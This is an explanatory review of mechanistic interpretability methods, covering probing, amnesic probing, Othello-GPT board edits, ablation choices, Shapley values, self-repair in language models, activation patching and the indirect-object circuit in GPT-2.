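Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks on data that made certain information useless for the task. The networks had to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For one version of the training data, the researchers kept only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense never varied and could not help with the task.

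A classifier could still recover tense from the networks' activations. For one network, its accuracy was 82.8%, compared with 82.9% for a network of the same design trained on an equal amount of ordinary data. Chance accuracy was 50%. The researchers made sure that no word that gives away the tense appeared in both the classifier's training and test sentences, so the classifier could not simply have memorised those words.

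Much of this information came from the lists of numbers the networks started with for each word, which another system had learned from a large body of text. When the researchers started from random numbers instead, accuracy on tense fell to about 61%. This was still above chance, and still about the same whether or not tense could help with the task.

They also built an artificial task in which a network judged whether two strings of letters began with the same letter. They inserted the letter "c" at random into half the strings, which did not affect the answer. A classifier could still detect the "c" from the activations with accuracy well above chance. Smaller networks did the task equally well but held less of this information, so networks may retain irrelevant information partly because they have spare capacity.

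### Removing the property

If a network uses a property, removing the property should make its output worse. Elazar and colleagues tested this in BERT with a method they call amnesic probing. They trained a linear classifier for the property, with weights W, and multiplied every activation by a matrix P chosen so that WP = 0. This removes the directions the classifier relied on and leaves the others unchanged. They repeated the process, training a new classifier on the altered activations each time, until a linear classifier did barely better than guessing the most common label. BERT's last step then predicted words from the final altered activations.

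Removing any directions may do damage, so they also removed the same number at random. Before any removal, BERT predicted about 94% of the words correctly. (The words were visible in the input, which makes this easy.)

| Property removed | Accuracy of the classifier before removal | Directions removed | Words correct after removal | Words correct after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations between words | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
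| Part of speech, 45 types | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

The classifier could find the start of a phrase fairly well, but removing that information did no harm. Parts of speech did matter. When BERT had to predict hidden words from their context, removing information about the 12 parts of speech cut accuracy on conjunctions from 78% to 4%, but on nouns only from 43% to 34%. In sentences the researchers inspected, BERT's prediction changed from "and" to "rotate" and from "of" to "say".

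Elazar and colleagues also conclude that BERT needs the grammatical relations, but this is less convincing. They removed 738 of the 768 directions, and removing random directions did almost as much damage. When words were hidden, both kinds of removal left accuracy at 4.7%. By their own rule, if random removal does similar damage, there is no evidence that BERT uses the information.

The results for phrases are also limited, because they come from BERT's final layer and the network may use phrase boundaries earlier. In the version with hidden words, removing phrase boundaries from some middle layers did reduce accuracy. The method also removes only information that a linear classifier can find, and later layers can sometimes rebuild it. After the researchers removed part-of-speech information from any one of the first seven layers, classifiers on later layers could recover it with accuracy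 only 6 to 13 points below normal, at least when the words were visible.

Harding raises the further problem that the same activations carry many kinds of information. Suppose BERT correctly prefers "waves" to "wave" in "The man with the children ___ at us", and loses this preference when a researcher removes the information about which nouns are plural. The removal may also have damaged the information about which noun is the subject. Harding proposes training classifiers for other properties and checking that the removal doesn't change their predictions, though no one can check every property.

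### Othello-GPT

Researchers can list exactly what a network would have to keep track of in a board game, but not in language. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board. Each move must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A move can therefore change discs placed many turns earlier.

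Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer on 20 million Othello games made of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, such as E3 or D6, and the network learned to predict the next one. It never saw a board or the rules. Its top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time. Memorization does not explain this, because a second copy, trained without the quarter of all possible games that start at C5, still predicted illegal moves only 0.02% of the time.

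Li and colleagues then trained classifiers to predict from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear classifiers had error rates of at least 20%, only a few percentage points better than classifiers fitted to an untrained network. A classifier with one hidden layer reduced the error rate to 1.7%. They concluded that the network represented the board non-linearly.

Black and white turned out to be awkward labels for a linear classifier. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) instead labelled each disc as the current player's or the opponent's. Linear classifiers then reached 99.6% accuracy, compared with 75% for black and white, because the players alternate. If a direction in activation space marks the current player's discs, a high value means black on one move and white on the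 next, so no fixed direction separates the colours over a whole game. A classifier with a hidden layer can separate them by combining the direction with whose turn it is.

Ravichander and colleagues suggest that a negative result from a classifier can be more meaningful than a positive one. In the Othello case, though, the negative result came mostly from how people describe the board.

### Editing the board

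An accurate classifier does not show that the network chooses its moves by using the board, which could be a by-product like tense in the sentence networks. Li and colleagues therefore changed the board inside the network. They picked one square, say a white disc at E6, and adjusted the activations x until the classifier reported a black disc there:

x ← x − α · ∂L/∂x

Here L is the classifier's loss on the altered board and α sets the step size. This is gradient descent again, but it changes the activations and keeps all the weights fixed. The researchers had to repeat the edit at each layer from the fourth onwards, because later layers also use information from before the edit.

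To score the result, the researchers counted the legal moves on the altered board and took that many of the network's most probable moves. They then counted as errors any illegal moves in this set and any legal moves missing from it. Judged against the altered board, the network's predictions averaged 2.68 errors without the edit and 0.12 with it. On boards that no legal game could produce, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

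Nanda and colleagues got similar results with a simpler edit. Adding the direction for "mine" or "yours" to the activations reduced errors from 2.72 to 0.10, and adding the "empty" direction to erase a disc reduced them from 2.73 to 0.02. Baldwin (2024) also achieved nearly perfect edits in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*.

The edit is much stronger evidence than the decoding, for two reasons. First, if later layers did not use the board, changing it would not have changed the moves. Second, the moves changed as the rules of Othello require for each edited board, which random damage to the activations would be very unlikely to produce 1,000 times. The impossible boards are especially informative because no game in the network's training data could have led to one. They also show that the directions the classifier found keep their meaning on positions far from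 the classifier's training data.

Yuan and Søgaard (2025) extended the decoding to larger models in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*. They trained seven language models on Othello and recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy, using a method that does not need labelled boards.

### One model of the board or many rules

If the network always worked out the board first and the legal moves second, the board should be correct in an earlier layer than the moves. Nanda and colleagues checked this by applying their classifiers, and the network's own final step, to every layer. From about the middle of the game onwards, the moves were often correct in an earlier layer than the board. This was true even when they checked only the squares that make a move legal.

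Late in the game, the network may use shortcuts. When the board is nearly full, most empty squares are legal moves, so a network could do well by combining "this square is empty" with a simple fact about its neighbours. But edits to the network's internal representation of the board still worked on late positions, reducing errors from 1.99 to 0.11. Nanda and colleagues therefore suggest that the network contains several circuits for choosing moves, only some of which use that representation.

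Researchers who later tried to reverse-engineer Othello-GPT found evidence that it works out the board state using many separate rules, each covering a small part of the board. They could not rule out that it had also learned a single compact method. I would treat this doubt as separate from the one about shortcuts.

 

A patchwork of rules can still produce a representation of the board that the network uses to choose its moves. This representation would be real, though it might be wrong in positions that none of the rules covers. Shortcuts are a bigger challenge to the idea of a world model because they don't use this representation at all.

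Whether Othello-GPT has a "world model" also depends on the definition. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, require a simple function, such as a linear one, that turns the network's activations into a simplified description of the world. They add conditions to exclude trivial cases:

- The model is *learned* if no equally simple function could produce the same description directly from the input.
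- It is *emergent* if no equally simple function could produce it from the output.
- It is *causal* if the description predicts some aspect of the output, including when someone changes it.

A program can track a game perfectly without containing a model of it. For tic-tac-toe, it could look up every sequence of moves in a table.

In Othello-GPT, whether a square is occupied does not meet the first condition, because a linear function of the input can detect whether the square's name has appeared in the list of moves. The colours of the discs do meet it, because they depend on the order and position of many moves. They plausibly meet the second condition too, since a list of legal moves does not determine the colours of many discs. The edits satisfy the third. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg say that the network has an internal world model and also relies on brittle heuristics. They are more cautious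 about the maps of the world that researchers have decoded from language models, because simple counts of which words occur together already contain a rough linear map.

### Harding's three conditions

Harding proposes three conditions for a pattern of activations to *represent* a property, in the sense in which a representation helps to explain what a system does. The activations must carry information about the property, the system must use that information for its task, and it must be possible for the activations to misrepresent the property.

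Othello-GPT clearly meets the first criterion. Harding's test for the second is to reduce the information, leave everything else unchanged, and see whether performance gets worse. The Othello experiments replaced the information instead. This is a more demanding test, because the moves had to change in a particular way. The low error rates also suggest that the edits left the other relevant squares intact, since damage to them would have produced wrong moves.

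The third condition is needed because carrying information is not enough to make error possible. A unit that is active on both French and Portuguese text carries information about whether a text is in one of those two languages. Its activity on Portuguese is an error only if the rest of the network treats that activity as a sign of French. *Use and usability* (2026) makes the same point about brain activity that occurs both for faces and for objects that look like faces. Calling the response to face-like objects a misrepresentation assumes something about what the activity is for or how other brain areas can read it.

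*Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that a test for representation need not include this condition, because representation and misrepresentation do not explain success or failure by themselves. The paper also objects to tying representation to a particular task, which Harding does.

The edits show that Othello-GPT can misrepresent the board, since its moves after an edit fit a position that differs from the real one. In Harding's own test, a researcher would instead find a position where the network gets a disc's colour wrong and plays an illegal move, correct the colour in the activations, and see whether the move becomes legal. Late positions are the obvious place to look because the classifiers are less accurate there. Nanda and colleagues could not tell whether the network has trouble computing the board at that stage or no longer needs it. Correcting the board should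 improve the network's moves if it has trouble computing the board, but make little difference if it has stopped using it.

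## Removing a component and measuring what breaks

Ablation removes a component along with everything it carries, whereas amnesic probing deletes only one property from a layer's activations. The researcher runs the network twice on the same inputs, once normally and once with the component's activation replaced, and compares the outputs. If ablating the French unit makes the model worse at French, then the model's performance on those inputs depends on the unit, at least with that particular replacement. The drop in performance does not show which operation the unit performs or why training produced it.

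### Choosing the replacement

Later layers always need a value from the component, so an ablation has to supply one. There are three common choices:

- *Zero ablation* sets the activation to zero, on the assumption that zero is the component's neutral state.
- *Mean ablation* sets it to the component's average over a reference set of inputs, on the assumption that the average says nothing about the current input.
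- *Resample ablation* copies the activation from another input, picked at random. It assumes that a realistic value from an unrelated input does no harm beyond removing the original. A single copied value may be unusual, so researchers average over many.

These assumptions often fail. As *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out, there is no reason to expect zero to be neutral. Suppose the French unit's activation is 10 on French text and 6 on all other text. Zero is then far below anything the later layers received in training. If half the reference texts are French, the mean is 8, which never occurs either. Resampling will often supply a 6, which is a normal value but indicates that the text is not French, while the network's other activations still indicate that it is.

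Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call this second kind of damage spoofing. Deletion is the loss of what the component carried about the input. Spoofing is the insertion of false information, which can make the network treat the input as a different one, or leave it with a combination of activations that never arose in training. Only deletion bears on how important the component was. To reduce spoofing, Li and Janson search for the constant that does the least damage:

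a* = argmin over a of E[ L(M_a(X), M(X)) ]

Here M(X) is the network's normal output on input X, M_a(X) is its output with the activation fixed at a, and L measures the difference. A constant carries no information about the input, so any extra damage under the other methods must come from the replacement value. Li and Janson tested this on the attention heads and neuron blocks of GPT-2, using sentences that the model had to complete with the right name. For the median component, their method did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 33.0% as much as mean ablation and 17.7% as much as resampling. By this measure, almost nine tenths of the damage under zero ablation came from using zero as the replacement value rather than from losing the component.

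Zero can even strengthen the signal that the researcher wants to remove. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied models judging whether statements are true, and paired each statement with an otherwise identical one of the opposite kind. They place any replacement value v on a scale:

λ = 2(m − v)/Δ

where m is the midpoint of the neuron's activations on the two statements and Δ is its activation on the partner minus its activation on the original. At λ = 1 the neuron has its normal value, at 0 it no longer distinguishes the statements, and at −1 it has its partner's value. Now take a neuron with an activation of 6 on a true statement and 4 on the false one. Setting it to zero gives λ = −5 on the true statement, which indicates "false" far more strongly than a real false statement does. On the false statement it gives λ = +5, an exaggerated version of the correct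 signal.

The choice of replacement value matters at least as much when researchers run the test in reverse, keeping only the components they think produce a prediction and replacing all the others. In *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), keeping the same components preserved the prediction in 33% of cases when the others were replaced with zeros, but in only 3% when they were replaced with resampled values. Using zeros made the kept components look more sufficient partly because it also removed components that had been suppressing the prediction.

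The result of an ablation also depends on the test inputs. If every test sentence is French, the French unit's mean is 10, so mean ablation doesn't change it and the unit looks irrelevant to French. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) reports that forcing attention in trained networks to spread evenly over all positions lowered accuracy by only 0.6% on average on data like the training data, but had substantial effects on data of a different kind. The two effects were only weakly correlated (0.24). The paper suggests that backup circuits may compensate on familiar data and become unreliable elsewhere, and concludes that an ablation with no effect is weak evidence against a proposed mechanism.

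### When either of two components is enough

Suppose a network gives the correct output as long as component A or component B is intact. Compare it with a network that needs both. If V is 1 for a correct output and 0 otherwise, the results are:

| Intact components | V if either is enough | V if the network needs both |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| A only | 1 | 0 |
| B only | 1 | 0 |
| A and B | 1 | 1 |

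In the network where either component is enough, ablating A alone gives A a score of V(A, B) − V(B) = 1 − 1 = 0, and B also scores 0. Removing both destroys the behaviour, but a researcher who ablates one component at a time would conclude that neither matters.

*Methods matter*, a guide to lesion techniques in animals, describes a similar arrangement in primates. Stimulating either the frontal eye field or the superior colliculus triggers rapid eye movements. Permanently removing either one causes only a temporary deficit, but removing both causes a lasting one. Language models have comparable cases. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) searched for sets of attention heads whose removal produces a chosen language impairment. In 50 of 54 cases, the set contained at least two heads, and removing any one of them alone did not produce the impairment.

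More careful measurement of the intact network may not distinguish a dormant backup from a component that does nothing. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that the two can have the same activation, the same local influence on the output and the same single-ablation score. They propose ablating the main components first, then ablating each remaining component in turn and measuring how much more damage this does than when the main components are intact. This needs only a few runs per candidate, but the researcher must already know which main components to remove.

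The Shapley value does not require that knowledge. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in the 1950s as a way to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. For a network, imagine starting with every component removed and restoring them one at a time. A component's Shapley value is the amount by which its return improves performance, averaged over every possible order. With A and B there are two orders:

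- **A, then B:** restoring A raises V from 0 to 1, and restoring B adds 0.
- **B, then A:** restoring B raises V from 0 to 1, and restoring A adds 0.

Each component therefore gets (1 + 0)/2 = 1/2. For n components the formula is

φᵢ = (1/n!) Σ_R [ V(Sᵢ(R) ∪ {i}) − V(Sᵢ(R)) ]

where R runs over all n! orders and Sᵢ(R) is the set of components restored before i. The values always add up to the difference between the full network's performance and its performance with everything removed. In this example they add up to 1, while the single-ablation scores add up to 0.

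The Shapley value, however, doesn't distinguish the two networks. In the network that needs both components, whichever comes second adds 1, so A and B again get one half each. Single ablation does distinguish them, since it gives each component 1 in this network and 0 in the one where either component is enough.

### Shapley values in real networks

Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, estimated Shapley values in small networks that classify handwritten digits, in the language model Mixtral 8x7B and in a network that generates faces.

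Some of the digit networks had 200 neurons between input and output. When training penalised large weights, accuracy depended on a small share of these neurons. Removing the 40 with the highest values reduced accuracy to chance, while removing the other 160 did not lower it. Without the penalty, accuracy was still 50% after removing the top 40.

Mixtral has 256 blocks called experts, eight in each of its 32 layers, and uses two per layer for each token. Dixit and colleagues scored every expert on arithmetic, identifying languages and naming capital cities. One expert near the start of the network mattered for all three tasks. Removing it cut average accuracy by 16%, from 87.8%, while removing the other seven in its layer made no significant difference. On a separate set of school maths problems, removing the 70 experts that had contributed least to arithmetic lowered accuracy by 14%, about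 as much as removing a single high-scoring one.

For the face generator, researchers computed each unit's contribution to every pixel. When they removed a group of units that produced teeth, the network drew a smile with closed lips rather than leaving a hole in the face. The effect of an ablation evidently depends on what the remaining components can do, as well as on what the removed ones did.

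The method takes a lot of computation. The number of possible orders for 256 experts has 507 digits, so Dixit and colleagues sampled 1,000 of them, which took just under nine days on one high-end graphics processor. Another drawback is that, in a random order, a component returns on average when half of the others are still missing, so its score mixes its contribution to the working network with its effects in badly damaged ones, where spoofing is likely to be worse. Dixit and colleagues also point out that their values measure what a unit contributes, not how it does so. For example, the expert that matters for every task could be doing almost anything that all the tasks need.

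### Self-repair in language models

Redundancy in language models is usually partial. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) compared two measures of a layer's importance in a model with 7 billion weights. The direct effect is how much the layer's output adds to the logit of the most likely next token (the score used to compute that token's probability). The total effect is how much that logit changes when researchers ablate the layer and let later layers react. They expected the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect, since an ablation can also disrupt later layers. Across 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played, the total effect was smaller for most prompts and layers.

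Later layers compensated for part of the loss. When the researchers ablated one attention layer by resampling, a later attention layer often contributed more. They named this the hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads. Late blocks of neurons, which normally lower the logit of the leading token, also lowered it less. These two changes were strongest in the middle layers, where together they restored about 70% of the lost logit. After ablations at layer 23 of 32, the missing layer's direct effect accounted for 92% of the variance in the compensation.

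That regularity largely disappears at a finer scale. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated single attention heads in several model families on ordinary text. They define self-repair as the change in the logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair on average, but the amount varied greatly from one token to the next. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original direct effect, so the model predicted better without the head. So no fixed correction factor could turn an ablation score into a head's true contribution.

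Some self-repair involves no other component taking over. Before computing logits, the model divides its final list of numbers by a measure S of the list's overall size. Removing a head usually makes the list smaller, so the division leaves everything else larger:

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

where S′ is the size after the ablation. With a logit of 15, a head that contributed 0.5 and a ratio S/S′ of just 1.02, the change is 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. Rushing and Nanda estimate, roughly, that this rescaling makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect. It also depends on the replacement. For one head, on the tokens where it mattered most, the ratio was above 1 in 91% of cases with resampling, 99% with the mean and 100% with zero.

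They also found neurons that partly cancel the output of earlier components. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, ablating the head removes both contributions, so the logit falls by only 0.3. The drop is small because the neuron stops subtracting, not because another component replaces the head.

Ahmad and colleagues argue that self-repair generally works this way. In four language models, one or two neurons carried more than half of the model's ability to tell true statements from false ones. The researchers gradually varied the strength λ of the signal in these neurons and measured each later unit's contribution E to the answer. The contributions followed a straight line, E = c + γλ, where c and γ are constants for each unit. If a unit were a backup that switched on only when the signal was lost, its contribution would stay flat and then rise. Of 81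 later units, 68 had a slope γ reliably different from zero. In 52 of those the slope was negative, so the unit worked against the signal even in the intact model. Rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the compensation. The study covers only one true-or-false task, and the researchers chose units whose weights link them to words about truth and falsehood, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere.

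Independent evidence shows that layers often oppose earlier ones in intact models. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that in five of seven model families each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer added. The next layer opposed the previous layer's output more when they amplified it, and often added something similar when they removed it. This cannot fully explain self-repair, because GPT-2 shows self-repair without this pattern. When Gong and colleagues removed three heads that help GPT-2 choose between two names, its preference for the correct name fell only from 2.57 to 2.29 because backup heads contributed more.

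Both processes can occur together. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten attention heads one by one from Pythia-410M. The backup heads' response grew with each removal, while other heads' suppression of the output fell almost to zero.

The term "self-repair" suggests a purpose that these experiments do not establish. McGrath and colleagues note that the effect protects a model against damage it never meets in use. An earlier suggestion was that models learn it from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of the network, but their model was trained without it. They speculate that training sometimes breaks components by accident, which would favour networks that can cope. Rushing and Nanda first assumed that models repaired themselves on purpose, but after finding the rescaling they came to suspect that the repair was a by-product. If Ahmad and colleagues are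 right, training probably kept the opposing units because of something they do in the intact network.

### Lesions in animals

The zebra finch experiments by Otchy and colleagues (2015) show how much the method of removal can change the result. Suddenly silencing the song region disrupted singing at once, while permanently damaging it caused only a temporary deficit. Hu and colleagues cite this study together with Young, Hilgetag and Scannell (2000), who argued against inferring a region's function from the effects of a lesion. Experimenters observe the combined effect of the damage and the rest of the brain's response to it.

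A behaviour can recover even when the original neural activity has not fully returned. In *Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics*, researchers permanently blocked inhibitory neurons in a song region of the zebra finch brain. The birds' song recovered, although the region's activity had returned only partly to normal.

Ablation in a neural network is closer to sudden silencing than to permanent damage, because the weights stay fixed and later layers respond within the same run, with no chance to learn. To imitate permanent damage, a researcher would have to remove the component and then resume training. If performance recovered, that would show that a network can learn the task without the component, but the component might still have been essential before its removal.

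## Replacing activations with those from a contrasting input

Resample ablation replaces a component's activation with one from a random input, which removes all the information the activation carried. In activation patching, the researcher takes the new activation from an input that differs from the original in one chosen way. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains the advantage with a model completing "The Colosseum is in". The model's activations carry the language of the sentence, the identity of the landmark and the fact that the sentence is about a location. Ablating a component harms the model's performance if the component carries any of these. Patching in activations from the same sentence in Italian changes only the language, and patching from "The Louvre is in" changes only the landmark.

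### Three runs and a score

Researchers have studied one task more than any other with this method. The model has to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe the usual procedure as three runs:

1. **Clean run:** the researcher runs the model on this prompt and stores its activations. The right answer is "Mary".
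2. **Corrupted run:** the researcher changes the second "John" to "Mary", which makes "John" the right answer, and records the output.
3. **Patched run:** the researcher runs the corrupted prompt again but gives one component its stored activation from the clean run.

The usual measure of the output is the logit difference LD, which is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". The component's score is

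score = (LD_patched − LD_corrupted) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupted)

Suppose the logit difference is 3 in the clean run, −1 in the corrupted run and 2 in the patched run. The score is then (2 + 1)/(3 + 1) = 0.75, so patching this one activation restores three quarters of the gap between the corrupted and clean runs. A score of 0 means the patch did not change the logit difference, and a negative score means it pushed the model further towards "John". Researchers repeat the patched run for every component and average the scores over hundreds of prompt pairs.

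### Restoring and corrupting

The researcher can also corrupt a component in a clean run instead of restoring it in a corrupted one, which amounts to resample ablation with a carefully chosen input. Heimersheim and Nanda explain that restoring an activation tests whether it is sufficient to bring the behaviour back, while corrupting it tests whether it is necessary to maintain the behaviour.

The two tests can give opposite results. If either of two components is enough to produce the correct output, corrupting one has no effect on the output, as with ablation, but restoring one restores it. If the network needs both, the results are reversed. A researcher who patches single components in only one direction will therefore miss both components in one of these two cases.

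"Sufficient" also has a narrow meaning here, because a component that restores a behaviour may still depend on other components. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination by raising the logit of "Prize". If the corrupted prompt consists of random words, restoring the neuron brings back "Prize", but only because its activation was computed in the clean run, using the head and both words. Restoring only the head has no effect, since "Peace" is still missing. Corrupting either the head or the neuron in the clean run breaks the behaviour.

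Patching also preserves whatever the two prompts have in common. If a researcher patches between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of", components that respond to the mention of a political leader, or that make the answer a country, will score zero even if they are necessary for the model to answer.

### The indirect-object circuit

Wang, Variengien and colleagues used these methods in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) to explain how GPT-2 small completes the sentence about Mary and John. The model has 144 attention heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers. It gives the right name a higher logit than the other name 99.3% of the time, with an average difference of 3.56. To do the task, it would be enough to find the names, discard the one that appears twice and output the other.

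Ordinary patching affects everything downstream of the patched component, so it cannot show whether a head acts on the output directly or through other heads. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to separate the two. They ran the model on a normal sentence, but replaced one head's direct input to the output with its activation from a sentence with three unrelated names, while all other heads kept their original activations. Three heads in the last layers strongly raised the logit difference by this direct route, and two lowered it. The researchers then looked for heads that affect what those three attend to, and worked backwards in this way to the names in the prompt, identifying 26 heads in seven classes.

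| Class of head | What it mainly attends to | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | First "John", from the word after it | Copies information about "John" to that word |
| Duplicate token | First "John", from the second | Signals that the name is a repeat, and where it first appeared |
| Induction | The word after the first "John", from the second "John" | Sends the same signal by another route |
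| S-inhibition (S for subject) | Second "John", from the end of the prompt | Makes the name movers attend less to "John" |
| Name mover | "Mary", from the end of the prompt | Raises the logit of the name it attends to |
| Negative name mover | "Mary", from the end of the prompt | Lowers the logit of the name it attends to |
| Backup name mover | Varies from head to head | Does the name movers' work after their removal |

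To check that name movers copy names, the researchers computed what each head would output if it attended entirely to a given name. That name was among the five highest-scoring words in over 95% of cases, compared with under 20% for an average head.

They also tested what the duplicate token and induction heads pass on. When they patched in these heads' outputs from sentences where the repeated name had first appeared in a different position, the logit difference fell at least 88% as much as when they patched the S-inhibition heads. When they used sentences with a different repeated name in the same position, it fell less than 8% as much. The heads therefore pass on the repeated name's position and hardly anything about which name it is, a distinction that an ablation could not have shown.

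To test the whole circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced the activation of every head outside it with that head's average over sentences with three unrelated names. The logit difference fell by 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of it. This is weaker evidence for the circuit than it seems, because a smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, although it leaves out heads that clearly affect the output. They also left all the blocks of ordinary neurons intact, and the model cannot do the task without them.

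A stricter test removes the same heads from the circuit and the full model and checks whether the two still perform alike. They did when the researchers removed random sets of heads or whole classes of heads. But when the researchers searched for the sets that caused the most disagreement, they found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference.

Wang and colleagues used the circuit to predict a weakness in the model. If the model picks out "John" because it is repeated, repeating "Mary" as well should cause more wrong answers. When they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the last one, the share of wrong answers rose from 0.7% to 23%. Inserting a sentence about John instead reduced the share to 0.4%, so the added length did not cause the errors. On the altered prompts, however, the S-inhibition heads also attended to the second "Mary", which the original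 analysis does not cover.

Later tests found more variation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) cites work by uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso in which the circuit failed systematically on some ordinary inputs. It also cites Franco and colleagues, who traced the circuit for each prompt separately and found that they fell into families. A name mover could carry entirely different signals in different sentence templates and still do the same job.

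### How the second prompt changes the answer

The researcher has several reasonable choices of second prompt for "Mary and John … John", and Heimersheim and Nanda list what each one tests.

| Second prompt | What changes |
|---|---|
| Mary and John … Mary | The answer and its position |
| John and Mary … Mary | The answer, but not its position |
| Alice and Bob … Charlie | All the names, and the fact that one is repeated |

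Zhang and Nanda compared two contrasts by restoring each head in turn and counting it as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. When they changed only the repeated name, they detected three of the four S-inhibition heads but at most one of the three name movers. When they instead replaced the first two names with random ones, they detected all three name movers and no S-inhibition heads. An S-inhibition head steers the name movers away from "John", but this does not help when the prompt has no "Mary" for them to copy.

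The same thing happens when researchers corrupt heads in a clean run. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues ranked all 144 heads this way in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026). The sixth head in the sixth layer, an induction head, ranked second when the other prompt had three unrelated names, but fell outside the top 26 when the other prompt had the same names swapped. A prompt with swapped names still contains a repeated name, so a head that detects repetition contributes less to the difference. The claim that this head "matters for the task" is therefore incomplete without the prompt it was tested against.

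Heimersheim and Nanda recommend making small changes to the input when searching for a component's role, because small changes narrow down what the component tracks. To confirm a finished circuit, they recommend changing everything the circuit is supposed to handle.

### Interactions between components

Vaidyanathan and colleagues also worked out why restoring and corrupting give different scores. Let Y be the logit difference. Then

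restoring effect = Y(corrupted run, head clean) − Y(corrupted run)

corrupting effect = Y(clean run) − Y(clean run, head corrupted)

If the head added a fixed amount to the output, its corrupting and restoring effects would be equal. The corrupting effect minus the restoring effect is the interaction, which measures how much the head's influence depends on the rest of the network. One name mover had a restoring effect of 2.575 and a corrupting effect of only 0.294, an interaction of −2.281. It ranked first by restoring effect and twelfth by corrupting effect. The duplicate token and previous token heads showed the opposite pattern. Restoring them did almost nothing, because their signal is useful only if the components that respond to it also have the other information they need.

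The interaction cannot be larger than the product of three quantities: how far the change of prompt moves the head's activation, how far it moves everything that bypasses the head, and how sharply the later layers' response curves. The interaction is therefore small when the prompts are very similar. On a task where the prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, the two rankings of GPT-2 small's heads had a correlation of 0.996. With three unrelated names as the contrast in the task about Mary and John, the correlation was 0.51, and in the larger GPT-2 medium it was 0.15. Researchers cannot simply use similar prompts to avoid the problem, because these hide the induction heads.

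Groups of heads also interact. Corrupting the 26 heads of the circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but corrupting all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. Corrupting the other 118 heads lowered the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit was intact, but raised it by 1.08 when the circuit was already corrupted. No single score can describe the contribution of those 118 heads, because whether they help or hurt depends on the state of the circuit. Similarly, one of the backup heads hurt performance in the intact model but helped once the name movers were corrupted.

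Testing every combination of the 144 heads is impossible because there are about 2 × 10^43 of them. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) builds up sets of heads by testing them jointly in both directions. It compares this approach with ranking heads individually, but the two searches differ in goal as well as method, so the comparison does not show that joint testing causes the difference in results.

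Ranking components individually sometimes works well. *Specialist Mediators* (2026) looked for the components behind the effects of further training on a model with 410 million weights. Patching the five highest-scoring components together recovered 97% of the improvement in predicting answers to general-knowledge questions and 98% on medical research questions. Recovering the improvement on school maths problems took many more components. Patching the chosen components together like this takes little compute and shows whether the ranking has missed something important.

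### Tracing facts and editing them

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used patching to look for where a language model stores facts. In their method, causal tracing, the corrupted run uses the same prompt, but with random noise added to the numbers that represent its subject, such as "The Eiffel Tower". They then restored the original activations at one place at a time and measured how far the probability of the correct answer, "Paris", recovered. Restoring blocks of neurons had the largest effects in the early and middle layers, at the last token of the subject.

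Zhang and Nanda repeated this on GPT-2 XL, this time replacing the subject with another instead of adding noise. The peak near layer 16 mostly disappeared. Across their settings, noise gave a peak two to five times as high as replacement did. But on addition and subtraction in another model, replacement gave the sharper peak.

They suspect that noise disrupts the model's normal workings as well as removing the subject. In the task about Mary and John, the name mover heads normally give "Mary" an attention weight of 0.58. When the names were swapped, these heads behaved normally with the roles reversed, but with noise they split their attention between the names, at 0.26 and 0.21. Restoring the S-inhibition heads recovered the full logit difference after a swap, but only about half of it after noise.

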